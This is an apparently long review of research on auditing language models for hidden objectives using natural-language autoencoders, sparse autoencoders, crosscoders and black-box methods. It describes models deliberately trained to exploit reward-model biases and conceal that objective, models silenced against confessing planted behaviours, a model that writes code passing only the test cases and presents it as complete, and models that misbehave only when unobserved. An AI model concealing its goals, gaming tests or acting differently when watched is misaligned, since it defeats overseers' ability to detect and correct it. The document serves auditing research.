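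Agents got the idea that connected the model's habits from the NLA. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the activations across the model's reply, and found phrases like "known reward model biases". These phrases appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, but it helped them explain the ones they had already noticed, which are unexplained behaviours in the terms used earlier.

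Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also collected descriptions at that marker for nine prompts. Some prompts were general questions, and others, such as a request for an omelette recipe, were likely to bring out a bias. A few descriptions explicitly named the Oxford study, even for general prompts.

The comparison was not quite even, however, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the test model, which had been trained on the synthetic documents. The verbaliser's own training text did not contain them, but its starting weights still gave it an advantage that the SAE lacked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training draws out information the model already has. This is legitimate in an audit, since a developer can always copy its own model, but some of the information in a description might come from the verbaliser's weights rather than from the activation.

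Some evidence suggests that the verbaliser was not just repeating memorised information. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. A verbaliser that ignored its activation should have mentioned reward models at either layer. Similarly, earlier work found features for reward-model bias near the middle of the model but none later on.

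The difference between layers also shows how much the researchers' prior knowledge helped. They trained the NLA near the middle because earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias there. In their general evaluations of NLAs on three Claude models, they used the layer two-thirds of the way through. An auditor who chose that layer here would have learned about individual habits and missed the motive. With enough time, an auditor could try several layers, but each needs its own NLA, and training one takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

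Agents that could search only the data containing the synthetic documents did better than those that could search the whole collection. The latter mostly looked in the later stages of training, apparently because they assumed that misbehaviour starts there.

Success with one planted objective may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's fellows programme has since built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviours in language models and explains them by testing how changes to the prompt affect them. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of these changes no better than agents that read only the transcript. Predicting these effects is a different task from finding a hidden motive, and the behaviours may have had causes that were visible in the prompt. Researchers have also tested auditing tools on larger sets of models with planted behaviours,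 which provides broader evidence than this one game.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot, the NLA's description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out each description's claims about a text and check them against it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the subject, as when a description of a passage about a dynasty mentions a king who isn't in it. Further training made the descriptions more informative but did not make false claims less common.

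The researchers found two rough ways to sort true claims from false ones. A true claim is more likely than a false one to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting it usually harms the reconstruction more. The second test is too noisy to judge individual claims. In practice, they read the descriptions for recurring themes and don't rely on details.

Both of these patterns come from claims about the text, which anyone can check, but nobody can check a claim about a model's motives in the same way. The hidden-objective game avoids this problem only because its designers know the answer, so they could recognise a hit when a description named the Oxford study. An auditor without the training data might find that no such study exists and reasonably dismiss it as another invented detail, like the white jacket. Repeated references to reward-model bias would be harder to dismiss,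 but the auditor would still need to confirm the idea another way, such as by telling the model about a new bias and seeing whether the model adopts it.

An SAE has less room to make things up, since it outputs only how strongly each feature is active. It typically fails by leaving something out. A tool that sometimes makes things up may still be more useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because the auditor can test a wrong suggestion but not one that the tool never made.

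### A public copy of the model

The original test model is private. Sheshadri and colleagues made a public version by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same synthetic documents. They then trained it on pairs of replies to prefer the one that exploited more of the biases, and finally trained it to keep its objective secret. Like the original, it also exploited biases that they had left out of the pairs of replies.

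They examined the model with a public SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire had made for the ordinary version of Llama, and which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. The researchers ran the prompts from the second stage of training through the model, added up each feature's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study.

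An SAE trained without the synthetic documents had a single feature that connected many unrelated habits, which looks like a counterexample to the result on Claude Haiku. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that such SAEs might be useful in audits. But they could link the feature to the hidden objective because they had the documents and could see that it was active on them. Their summary calls the feature "related to reinforcement learning", which is generous, because in the ordinary Llama it is active mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects, including some text about machine learning.

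An auditor without those documents would probably have found a feature labelled as chemistry that was active on film recommendations, and might well have blamed a bad label. A more patient auditor could have noticed that the same feature was active on one odd habit after another and suspected a common cause. That would have been a real clue, but it wouldn't have identified the cause. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game with their model, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone win. Their result does show that further training can give a feature a new role, which a label written for the original model won't describe.

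An independent researcher later used the same model and SAE to study how the model concealed its objective. The researcher collected 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts, with one reply in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing it. The researcher averaged the activations over each reply, ran the averages through the SAE and compared the strengths of all 65,536 features. Testing that many features at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 3,300 false positives by chance, so the researcher divided the threshold by the number of features. Forty-three features passed and were more active when the model concealed its objective.

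Some of these features matched recognisable habits. One was most active on stock phrases about being an AI language model designed to help, and another on replies that praised the question and then avoided it. Someone reading a few dozen pairs would very likely have noticed both habits in the replies. The second feature also showed about half as large a difference when the researcher ran the same replies through the ordinary Llama, which had no objective to hide, so that part of the difference must come from the wording.

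The researcher knew from the start what the model was hiding and which replies hid it. The comparison therefore looked for a trait the researcher had already identified, concealment, and the same sorted examples could have been used equally well to build a contrastive direction. An auditor in the original game could not have made this comparison, because they had no replies in which the model confessed.

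## Tests on many models with planted behaviours

How well a tool does on the model trained to please its reward model may depend on peculiarities of that model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B and measured how often an agent could identify them with various tools, including an SAE. The benchmark is the closest available measure of how often this kind of search succeeds.

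### Fifty-six models and one agent

Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, show up in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. A model with "contextual optimism" gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and responds normally to everyone else. Another gets more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, with 40,000 documents per behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to confess to having the behaviour. They used ordinary fine-tuning for some, on replies with the confessions edited out, and KTO for the rest, which also uses examples of confessions to avoid. Each behaviour has four versions, one for each combination of training methods, making 56 models in total. Before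 this second stage of training, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models taught from conversations on about 9%. KTO reduced both rates to about 2% or less.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The researchers tried 13 configurations of tools, all of which let the agent chat with the model under study. They ran each configuration 16 times per model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. At the end of a run the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring is lenient, since a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses.

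Agents that could only chat succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. These were black-box tools, which only exchange text with the model. One makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's, and another makes it continue text with no chat format. Both worked much better when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once than when the agent wrote its own.

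White-box tools, which read or alter activations, did less well. The best was the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44% for the best white-box tool on the benchmark, so the SAE added at most about seven percentage points to conversation alone. It probably added less, because it helped with some behaviours and hurt with others.

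White-box tools helped most on models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents and been trained with ordinary fine-tuning not to confess it. They helped less on models that had learned it from conversations or been trained with KTO not to confess. When the researchers had used both conversations and KTO, agents with extra tools often did worse than agents with none. This is rather surprising, because training against confession targets what a model writes, and one might have expected it to affect tools that read activations less than tools that rely on text.

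### What the SAE showed the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues used the public SAE for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the same SAE that researchers had used on the public copy of the reward-model sycophant. They ran each model on 50 fixed prompts and kept the 50 most active features at every token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discarded features about syntax and other low-level properties, along with any token where the active features didn't form a coherent group. The agent received the labels of the remaining features but couldn't request features for a prompt of its own.

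This tool ranks features by how active they are, without comparing the model with the ordinary Llama, so features that are strong in any assistant will take up space on the agent's list. Wang and colleagues instead ranked features by how much they had changed, and found the toxic persona that way. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a later study of planted behaviours, ranks features both ways and keeps the top 150 from each ranking.

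The best case for the SAE involved a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses particular laws. The researchers had taught it from documents and silenced it by ordinary fine-tuning. Agents that could only chat never identified the behaviour in 16 runs. With the SAE, they identified it in three. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it found that the model was biased against regulation in this one area. (A caption in the announcement calls this behaviour contextual optimism, but no white-box tool helped with that one.)

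Three successes out of 16 is weak evidence. If the SAE made no difference, three successes among the 32 runs would all fall in the 16 SAE runs with probability (16 × 15 × 14) / (32 × 31 × 30), or about one in nine. The researchers also picked this case as an illustration, and the model was one of twelve they had used to tune the SAE tool's filter. The agent's steps are more convincing than the count because they lead from the features to the right questions and then to the answer.

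Other tools did better on the same model.

| Tool given to the agent | Successes in 16 runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0 |
| SAE features | 3 |
| Steering with a contrastive direction for confession-like openings | 5 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Having the model write user messages, with varied prompts | 16 |

Agents found contextual optimism in a similar way. When the model had to write a user's message, it often wrote one from someone who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations contained such users. The agents then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, agents succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in all 16 runs on a model trained on conversations.

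### From evidence to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an agent. In one test, they gave all of a tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked it for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 the behaviour and asked it to judge whether each piece of output pointed towards that behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

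The SAE's results on a model that cheats at programming illustrate the gap. When this model is given an impossible problem, it writes code that works only on the test cases and presents it as a full solution. The SAE list included a clearly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't identify the cheating.

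The researchers give three reasons for the gap. One is that agents tend to abandon a useful tool too soon. Agents usually had the model write user messages only five to ten times before going back to ordinary questions, even when told to use the tool often. This doesn't explain much about the SAE, because a single call returned all the information it could provide.

Noise probably matters more. A list of SAE features contains many irrelevant entries, and the agent has to choose among them without knowing what it is looking for. Bad leads also take up time that the agent could have spent on ordinary questions. For instance, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents spent time investigating those faults.

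The last reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. A label usually names a subject rather than a way of behaving, so the agent must ask questions to work out how the label relates to a trait. The programming label would fit a model that likes coding contests, one that is bad at them or one that cheats, and a feature for AI governance doesn't show whether the model is for or against it.

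For this reason, an SAE looks more useful when the judge knows the answer than it would be to someone searching for an unknown behaviour. The scores with and without an agent also aren't directly comparable, because the agent got features from 50 prompts, while the tests without an agent used features from only one, "What is your goal?"

### Better agents or better tools

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, concludes that the agent, rather than the tools, limits performance on this benchmark. This seems at least partly right. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not a strong investigator even for its time, and in the earlier game with one hidden objective, pooling the reports of several agents roughly tripled the success rate. A more capable agent would surely be better at inferring from "competitive programming" that the model cheats on tests.

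However, a better agent would also ask better questions without an SAE, so both rates would rise and the gap between them might not grow. Even a better agent can't use a feature that is missing from the SAE's dictionary. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the reward-model sycophant, an SAE trained on generic text still brought no reliable improvement.

Better tools have also greatly improved results, and the most striking example is a contrastive direction for honesty. Sheshadri and colleagues built theirs from a single pair of conversations that differed only in the last reply, which was honest in one and deceptive in the other. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests a direction built from a new set of contrasting examples, and applied differently, on the models taught from documents.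 Agents identified 83% to 91% of the behaviours with this direction, compared with 35% to 39% with the original one and 42% to 44% with no steering.

Agents identified 83% to 91% of the behaviours with it, 35% to 39% with the original honesty direction, and 42% to 44% with no steering.

Steering towards honesty makes the model more willing to describe whatever it has been hiding. The searcher has to name honesty in advance but not the planted behaviour, so a supervised direction, like the dictionary, can lead to traits that nobody listed. This approach depends on the model being able to describe its own behaviour, and models taught from documents had read such descriptions thousands of times.

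Shenoy and colleagues also get models to describe themselves, by training a small add-on called an introspection adapter. They plant known behaviours in many copies of a model and train one adapter to make every copy report its own behaviour. They then attach the adapter to a model with an unknown behaviour. Agents with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on the benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter attached, the public copy of the reward-model sycophant reported 16 of its 52 biases, but never the objective behind them.

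### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other tools on simpler secrets. They trained one group of models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and another to answer as though the user were a woman, or a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. A third kind of model followed an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and refused to reveal the instruction.

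A small language model acted as auditor. It saw one exchange with the model, plus the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. To choose which SAE features to show it, Cywiński and colleagues used a score that favours rare features:

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / share of tokens where the feature is active)

The strength of a feature is multiplied by about 9.2 if the feature is active on one token in 10,000, and by about 0.7 if it is active on half of all tokens. The rare feature with a strength of 1 therefore outranks the common one with a strength of 10. The auditor received either the labels of the top features or the words whose representations were closest to those features' directions.

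The table gives the auditor's scores out of 100. The first number in each cell is for ordinary prompts and the second is for prompts that ask for the secret directly. For the hidden instruction, the score measures how close the best of five guesses came.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 / 1 | 24 / 13 | 52 / 50 |
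| Words the model is leaning towards at a middle layer (logit lens) | 84 / 4 | 19 / 21 | 68 / 66 |
| Words closest to the activation | 85 / 3 | 49 / 52 | 56 / 58 |
| Labels of SAE features | 62 / 1 | 20 / 26 | 85 / 87 |
| Words closest to SAE features | 85 / 3 | 35 / 42 | 58 / 61 |
| A reply whose opening the researchers wrote | – / 4 | – / 96 | – / 95 |
| A message the model wrote as the user | – / 7 | – / 97 | – / 98 |

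SAE labels were the best white-box method for the user's gender, perhaps because gender is a broad concept that many labels can express. They did worse than single words on the secret word, and they slightly lowered the score for the hidden instruction on ordinary prompts. For these two secrets, comparing the activation directly with words did at least as well as an SAE. The two black-box methods in the last rows scored above 90 on both the instruction and the user's gender.

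The SAE did detect signs of the secrets. When Cywiński and colleagues took the labels from the original models, which had no secret, the auditor's scores on ordinary prompts fell to 19, 6 and 50. But the auditor was told what kind of secret to look for, such as a word or the user's gender, so its task was closer to searching for a trait by name than to discovering one.

### How far planted traits resemble ordinary ones

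An earlier draft of the same study shows how easily planting a behaviour can distort a test. Cywiński and colleagues first trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples related to their secrets. This left the models' activations constantly biased towards the secret, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

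AuditBench may have a milder form of the same problem, because all its models come from narrow fine-tuning. In the regulation case, the features for AI governance were active on prompts that had little to do with the subject, possibly because the model had been trained on thousands of documents about it. If a model became sceptical of regulation through ordinary training, those features might not be active on such prompts. *The Model Organism Lottery* likewise concludes that how well interpretability tools work on a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained the model.

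Planted behaviours can also be too easy for black-box tools to find. The invented users from Anthropic revealed the training data, and a natural habit might have no such data behind it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review their replies. They tried ten attacks that either supplied the start of a reply or had the model speak as someone other than the assistant, but these drew out the bad behaviour no more often than from control models where it had not been planted. The black-box methods that lead the benchmark might therefore do much worse on a trait with a narrow trigger.

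Some direct evidence suggests that traits already in a model are harder to detect. Shenoy and colleagues took two of the benchmark's behaviours and planted each one either before or after training the introspection adapter. Models reported a behaviour in 22% to 26% of replies when it was planted after this training, but in only 8% to 10% when it was planted before. A trait from ordinary training is more like the second case. However, adapters learn to report what has been added to a model, so SAEs might not have the same problem. An SAE trained on the finished model could have features for its natural traits, whereas the one in AuditBench was trained on a model without any of the planted behaviours.

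Kane and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model with the behaviour already hidden in it learns more readily from these examples. The method distinguished seven of the benchmark's smaller models, based on Qwen3 14B, from the ordinary version. Kane and colleagues had selected the seven by how clearly they showed their planted behaviours before this fine-tuning.

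The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes says it has run code when it has no way to run any. Training only 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as full fine-tuning did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search of prompts had ever elicited from the model. Planted and natural traits seem to be similar, at least on this test. But the test doesn't use an SAE, and it needs examples of the behaviour, so someone has to think of the behaviour first.

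Sheshadri and colleagues also found one unintended behaviour in AuditBench's models, though it is hardly a character trait. After finishing a reply, some models went on to write the user's next message. The researchers had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agents' investigations and look for behaviours other than the planted ones, and this was the only one they could reproduce. It appeared in 20% of the transcripts, almost all from models silenced with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the KTO training data, where an average of 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

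## Comparing models from different developers

Researchers made the planted behaviours by fine-tuning copies of existing models, so they could always compare a copy with its original. Someone comparing the characters of two companies' models has no such original. An ordinary SAE doesn't help much, because separately trained models represent the same concept with different directions. Their activations may also differ in length. Each activation has 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Some methods for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning therefore don't work here. One, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, works only on two checkpoints of the same model.

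### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for two models. Researchers run the same text through both, and the crosscoder computes one strength per feature from the two activations together. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss for models A and B as

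loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ × (sum over features of f × (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖))

Here f is a feature's strength, and dᴬ and dᴮ are its two directions. Their lengths can vary, unlike in the SAE described earlier, so they show how much each model uses the feature. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

If a feature's direction has length 3 in model A and length 1 in model B, R is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 or 0 means the feature is almost exclusive to one of them.

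People comparing two models want to find features that belong to only one of them, but shared features reduce the training loss more. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 1 per model. A shared feature then improves the loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and an exclusive feature by only 2. When dictionary entries are scarce, an exclusive feature gets an entry only if it is active about twice as often as a shared one. The easiest way for it to be active more often is to cover several unrelated things.

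This is roughly what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw when they compared two versions of a small Claude model. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. In artificial data, the problem appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. Dictionaries for real models are far too small to avoid it. The researchers got more readable exclusive features by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 entries for concepts common to both models and giving those entries a much lower penalty. This left the other entries freer to represent differences.

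### Reserving entries for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder instead divides the dictionary into features reserved for model A, features reserved for model B and shared features. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones. A feature reserved for A has a direction of length zero in B, so it can't reduce B's reconstruction error during training. Their main design reserves 5% of the 131,072 dictionary entries, or about 6,550, for each model.

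The activations being compared must also come from the same point in the text, but the two models split text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter stretch of tokens until both cover the same text, then keep each model's activation at the last token. This method aligned more than 99% of the texts they checked from start to finish. They trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots.

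A test of whether reserving entries helps used artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The dedicated design recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder or the design of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept.

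Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. That is reasonable if investigating a feature takes little effort. But the researchers chose the size of the reserved groups, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ, and training will fill most of the 6,550 entries whether or not there are that many differences to find.

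### Politics, copyright and ChatGPT

The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (the DeepSeek model). Claude Opus 4.1 labelled the reserved features and flagged any that seemed related to harm. The researchers then steered the models with the promising features.

| Model | Feature | Effect of steering | Expected from earlier work? |
|---|---|---|---|
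| Qwen3 8B | Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Up: defends the government. Down: discusses subjects it usually avoids | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B | Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad (three features) | Up: volunteers official positions | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Up: puts the United States above other countries | Yes |
| DeepSeek model | CCP alignment | Much as in Qwen | Yes |
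| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Up: worries about copyright in harmless requests. Down: attempts to reproduce protected works | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Up: repeats that it is ChatGPT | Not stated |

The evidence is strongest for the CCP alignment feature. When the researchers asked Qwen about the significance of 4 June 1989, it declined to answer. With the feature turned down, it described the protests, the army's suppression of them and reports of civilian deaths. With the feature turned up, it said that the government had been trying to maintain stability. The answers changed at modest strengths of −1.5 and +2, where a strength of 1 adds the feature at the highest level it reached in the training text. Turning the feature down changes Qwen's ordinary behaviour, so the feature probably helps cause that behaviour.

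Claude described the feature as terms related to human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, which suggests criticism of the government more than support for it. The feature seems to represent sensitive subjects. Steering showed how Qwen responds to them, which the label alone would not have shown.

The narrower features had stranger effects. When Qwen was asked "What's on your mind?" with the Hong Kong feature turned up, it said it was loyal to the principle of "one country, two systems". With the Taiwan feature at three times its usual maximum, Qwen claimed to be the only legitimate government of China. Turning these features down had no interpretable effect, so there is less reason to think that they shape Qwen's ordinary answers.

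The same is true of American exceptionalism in Llama. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, the unsteered model suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature at half its maximum, it ranked the United States first in economic power, military power, innovation and several other fields. This is a large effect for a small amount of steering, but the unsteered answer gives little sign of patriotism.

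Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the main features more systematically by steering on 30 prompts each and having Claude rate the answers. The CCP feature and the American feature each strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect in the other. To rule out a general tendency toward propaganda or national pride, the researchers also asked the models about other countries. With the CCP feature turned up, Qwen brought up the Communist Party when asked about controversies elsewhere. Llama, asked to describe Italy with the American feature turned up, described the United States. These results suggest that the features are tied to particular countries, although the Italy test used five times the feature's usual maximum.

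Finding CCP alignment in the DeepSeek model is a weaker replication than finding it in an unrelated model would be. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3 8B, as its name indicates, so the two may have inherited the trait from the same source.

### What the searchers already knew

Jiralerspong and Bricken say they expected the ideological features because of earlier work by Can Rager and colleagues on topics that language models refuse to discuss. The instructions for flagging features also listed censorship, so they were searching for these traits by name. A single question about Tiananmen Square would also have revealed the Qwen trait without a crosscoder.

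The copyright feature was unexpected. GPT-OSS-20B refused to write out the opening of a Harry Potter book, reasoning that the text was copyrighted. With the feature turned down to −4, its answers became much less coherent, but it agreed to write an opening paragraph. When asked for lines from a Taylor Swift song, it made some up, so the feature controls the refusal rather than access to a memorised text. With the feature turned up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and in its reasoning it considered whether an explanation of photosynthesis might be protected.

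This was a discovery for the two searchers, who were outsiders and hadn't thought to ask about copyright. The flagging instructions didn't mention it, and the label described the trait almost exactly, as AI responses "declining to reproduce copyrighted content". But OpenAI very likely knew about the trait already. When the model refused to quote song lyrics, its written reasoning cited a policy, which suggests that OpenAI had trained it to refuse, and anyone who asked for lyrics would have seen the refusal. The crosscoder is still useful for examining another company's model, since it can reveal traits that outsiders hadn't thought to look for.

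The ChatGPT feature is the least impressive of the finds. Claude labelled it as references to OpenAI as a non-profit organisation, and steering made the model repeat that it was ChatGPT only once its answers had started to become incoherent. An OpenAI model could be expected to have such a feature. Qwen, which comes from a different developer, also sometimes generated the claim that OpenAI had trained it when the researchers steered it with features translated from Llama that had nothing to do with identity.

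### How exclusive the features are

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted a test of exclusivity that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other, and steered both models. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the researchers computed

exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

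Features from the dedicated design got the top score more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder. All the features in the table above scored 5.

However, a score of 5 isn't rare or especially meaningful. A random sample of features with this score includes ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and Django, a tool for building websites. Both models can very probably represent winter weather, so these scores may instead reflect failures in translating features from one model to the other. In one published example, steering Llama with a feature for floating islands made it describe itself as a floating island resort, while steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat that "the user is the user". The behaviours differ, most likely because the translation failed.

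The researchers acknowledge that the score depends on the quality of the map. They also make a narrower claim than the word "exclusive" suggests. Finding a CCP feature only in Qwen means that Qwen has a distinct direction for the party's positions with no simple counterpart in Llama's activations. Llama may still contain information about those positions.

Most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, about 9,260 of the roughly 13,100 reserved features were active and had labels that passed a test of accuracy. Claude flagged 602 of these, and about 70% of the flagged features concerned sex, violence or hacking. Many came in pairs, with one in each model. For instance, both models had supposedly exclusive features for jailbreaks and for instructions on breaking into computer systems, yet both refused much the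 same requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models produce the same behaviour by different internal means. They found no such pairs for the ideological features, which is some evidence that those features do reflect differences in behaviour.

Only five features from this comparison had both a relevant label and a clear effect when steered. Others looked promising but had no consistent effect, including features for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 in Qwen, and for conservative attacks on the media and other groups in Llama. The researchers recommend the method as a first screen before other tests, and it would be hard to justify a stronger recommendation from these results.

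### Different runs, different features

Training a crosscoder involves some randomness, so Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5% design with three random seeds. They also trained one version that reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model, one that reserved 3%, and one standard crosscoder. Their paper gives two counts for how often the American feature appeared, two of three runs and four of five. An appendix shows that both are right, because the first covers only the 5% runs and the second adds the 1% and 3% runs.

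| Feature | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved | All dedicated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending abroad | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
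| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Larger reserved groups seem to help with narrow subjects such as Hong Kong. But the American feature appeared with only 1% reserved and was missing from one of the 5% runs, so luck also matters. Calling the CCP alignment result consistent slightly overstates it, because the runs didn't produce quite the same feature. In one run, the label covered authoritarian governments in general and communist ones in particular.

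The standard crosscoder contained a version of the CCP feature, but 1,897 other features ranked as more exclusive to Qwen, so someone who read only the top thousand would have missed it.

The obvious remedy is to train several crosscoders. If each run had a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three runs would find it about 96% of the time (1 − (1/3)³), though three runs are too few to estimate the per-run chance well. Training took about a day on one high-end GPU, but labelling is the larger burden, since each experiment took about half a million queries to Claude. Each additional run also adds thousands of false leads.

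Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that comparing models could have caught GPT-4o's overly sycophantic April 2025 update before its public release, but they did not test this. The update would also have been a difficult case for their method because it involved two versions of one model. In preliminary experiments on models before and after fine-tuning, they found matching "exclusive" features in both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a variant designed for narrow fine-tuning that might do better. Sycophancy was already a familiar trait by then, so OpenAI could have looked for it with a questionnaire.

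### Comparing what models write

A crosscoder requires access to both models' activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* instead compares models using only their answers. The researchers run every answer through the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of that model's SAE features are active anywhere in the text. A feature's frequency is the share of answers in which it is active. If a feature for rhetorical questions is active in 40% of one model's answers and at most 15% of any other model's, the difference is at least 25 percentage points.

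A language model receives the features with the largest differences and writes up to ten hypotheses about how the models differ. Another model then checks each hypothesis against the answers. This checks for the trait in unsteered behaviour, a test that most of the searches described so far skipped or left until later.

The researchers compared xAI's Grok-4 with nine other frontier models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the others. In one prompt, the user described eggs going into and out of a carton, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the description didn't include a basket and answered several versions of the question. It also invited further conversation 46 percentage points more often than the other models.

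This habit of querying the question is closer to a trait nobody had listed than anything the crosscoders found. The researchers started with ordinary prompts and no particular trait in mind, and a list of worrying traits wouldn't include it. The same paper has an even better example, a harmless quirk that very few people would have thought to measure. The researchers looked for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that occurred together more often in each new generation of OpenAI models. One pair linked role-play prompts with answers that treat objects as people. The researchers confirmed on 185 new role-play prompts that the habit had grown with each generation, until GPT-5 did it almost every time.

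The reader's dictionary limits what the method can find. The public SAE had labels for 61,521 of its 65,536 features, and the researchers think some of the rest may be missing because Goodfire, which made the SAE, removed many harmful features. If so, the SAE would be less useful for finding malice.

### Asking a language model instead

The alternative is to show a language model pairs of answers and ask how they differ. The study of Grok-4 compared the SAE with two versions of this method. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the language-model versions cost two to eight times as much. The saving is greatest when comparing many models, because the SAE processes each answer only once, whereas a language model has to process the answers again for every comparison.

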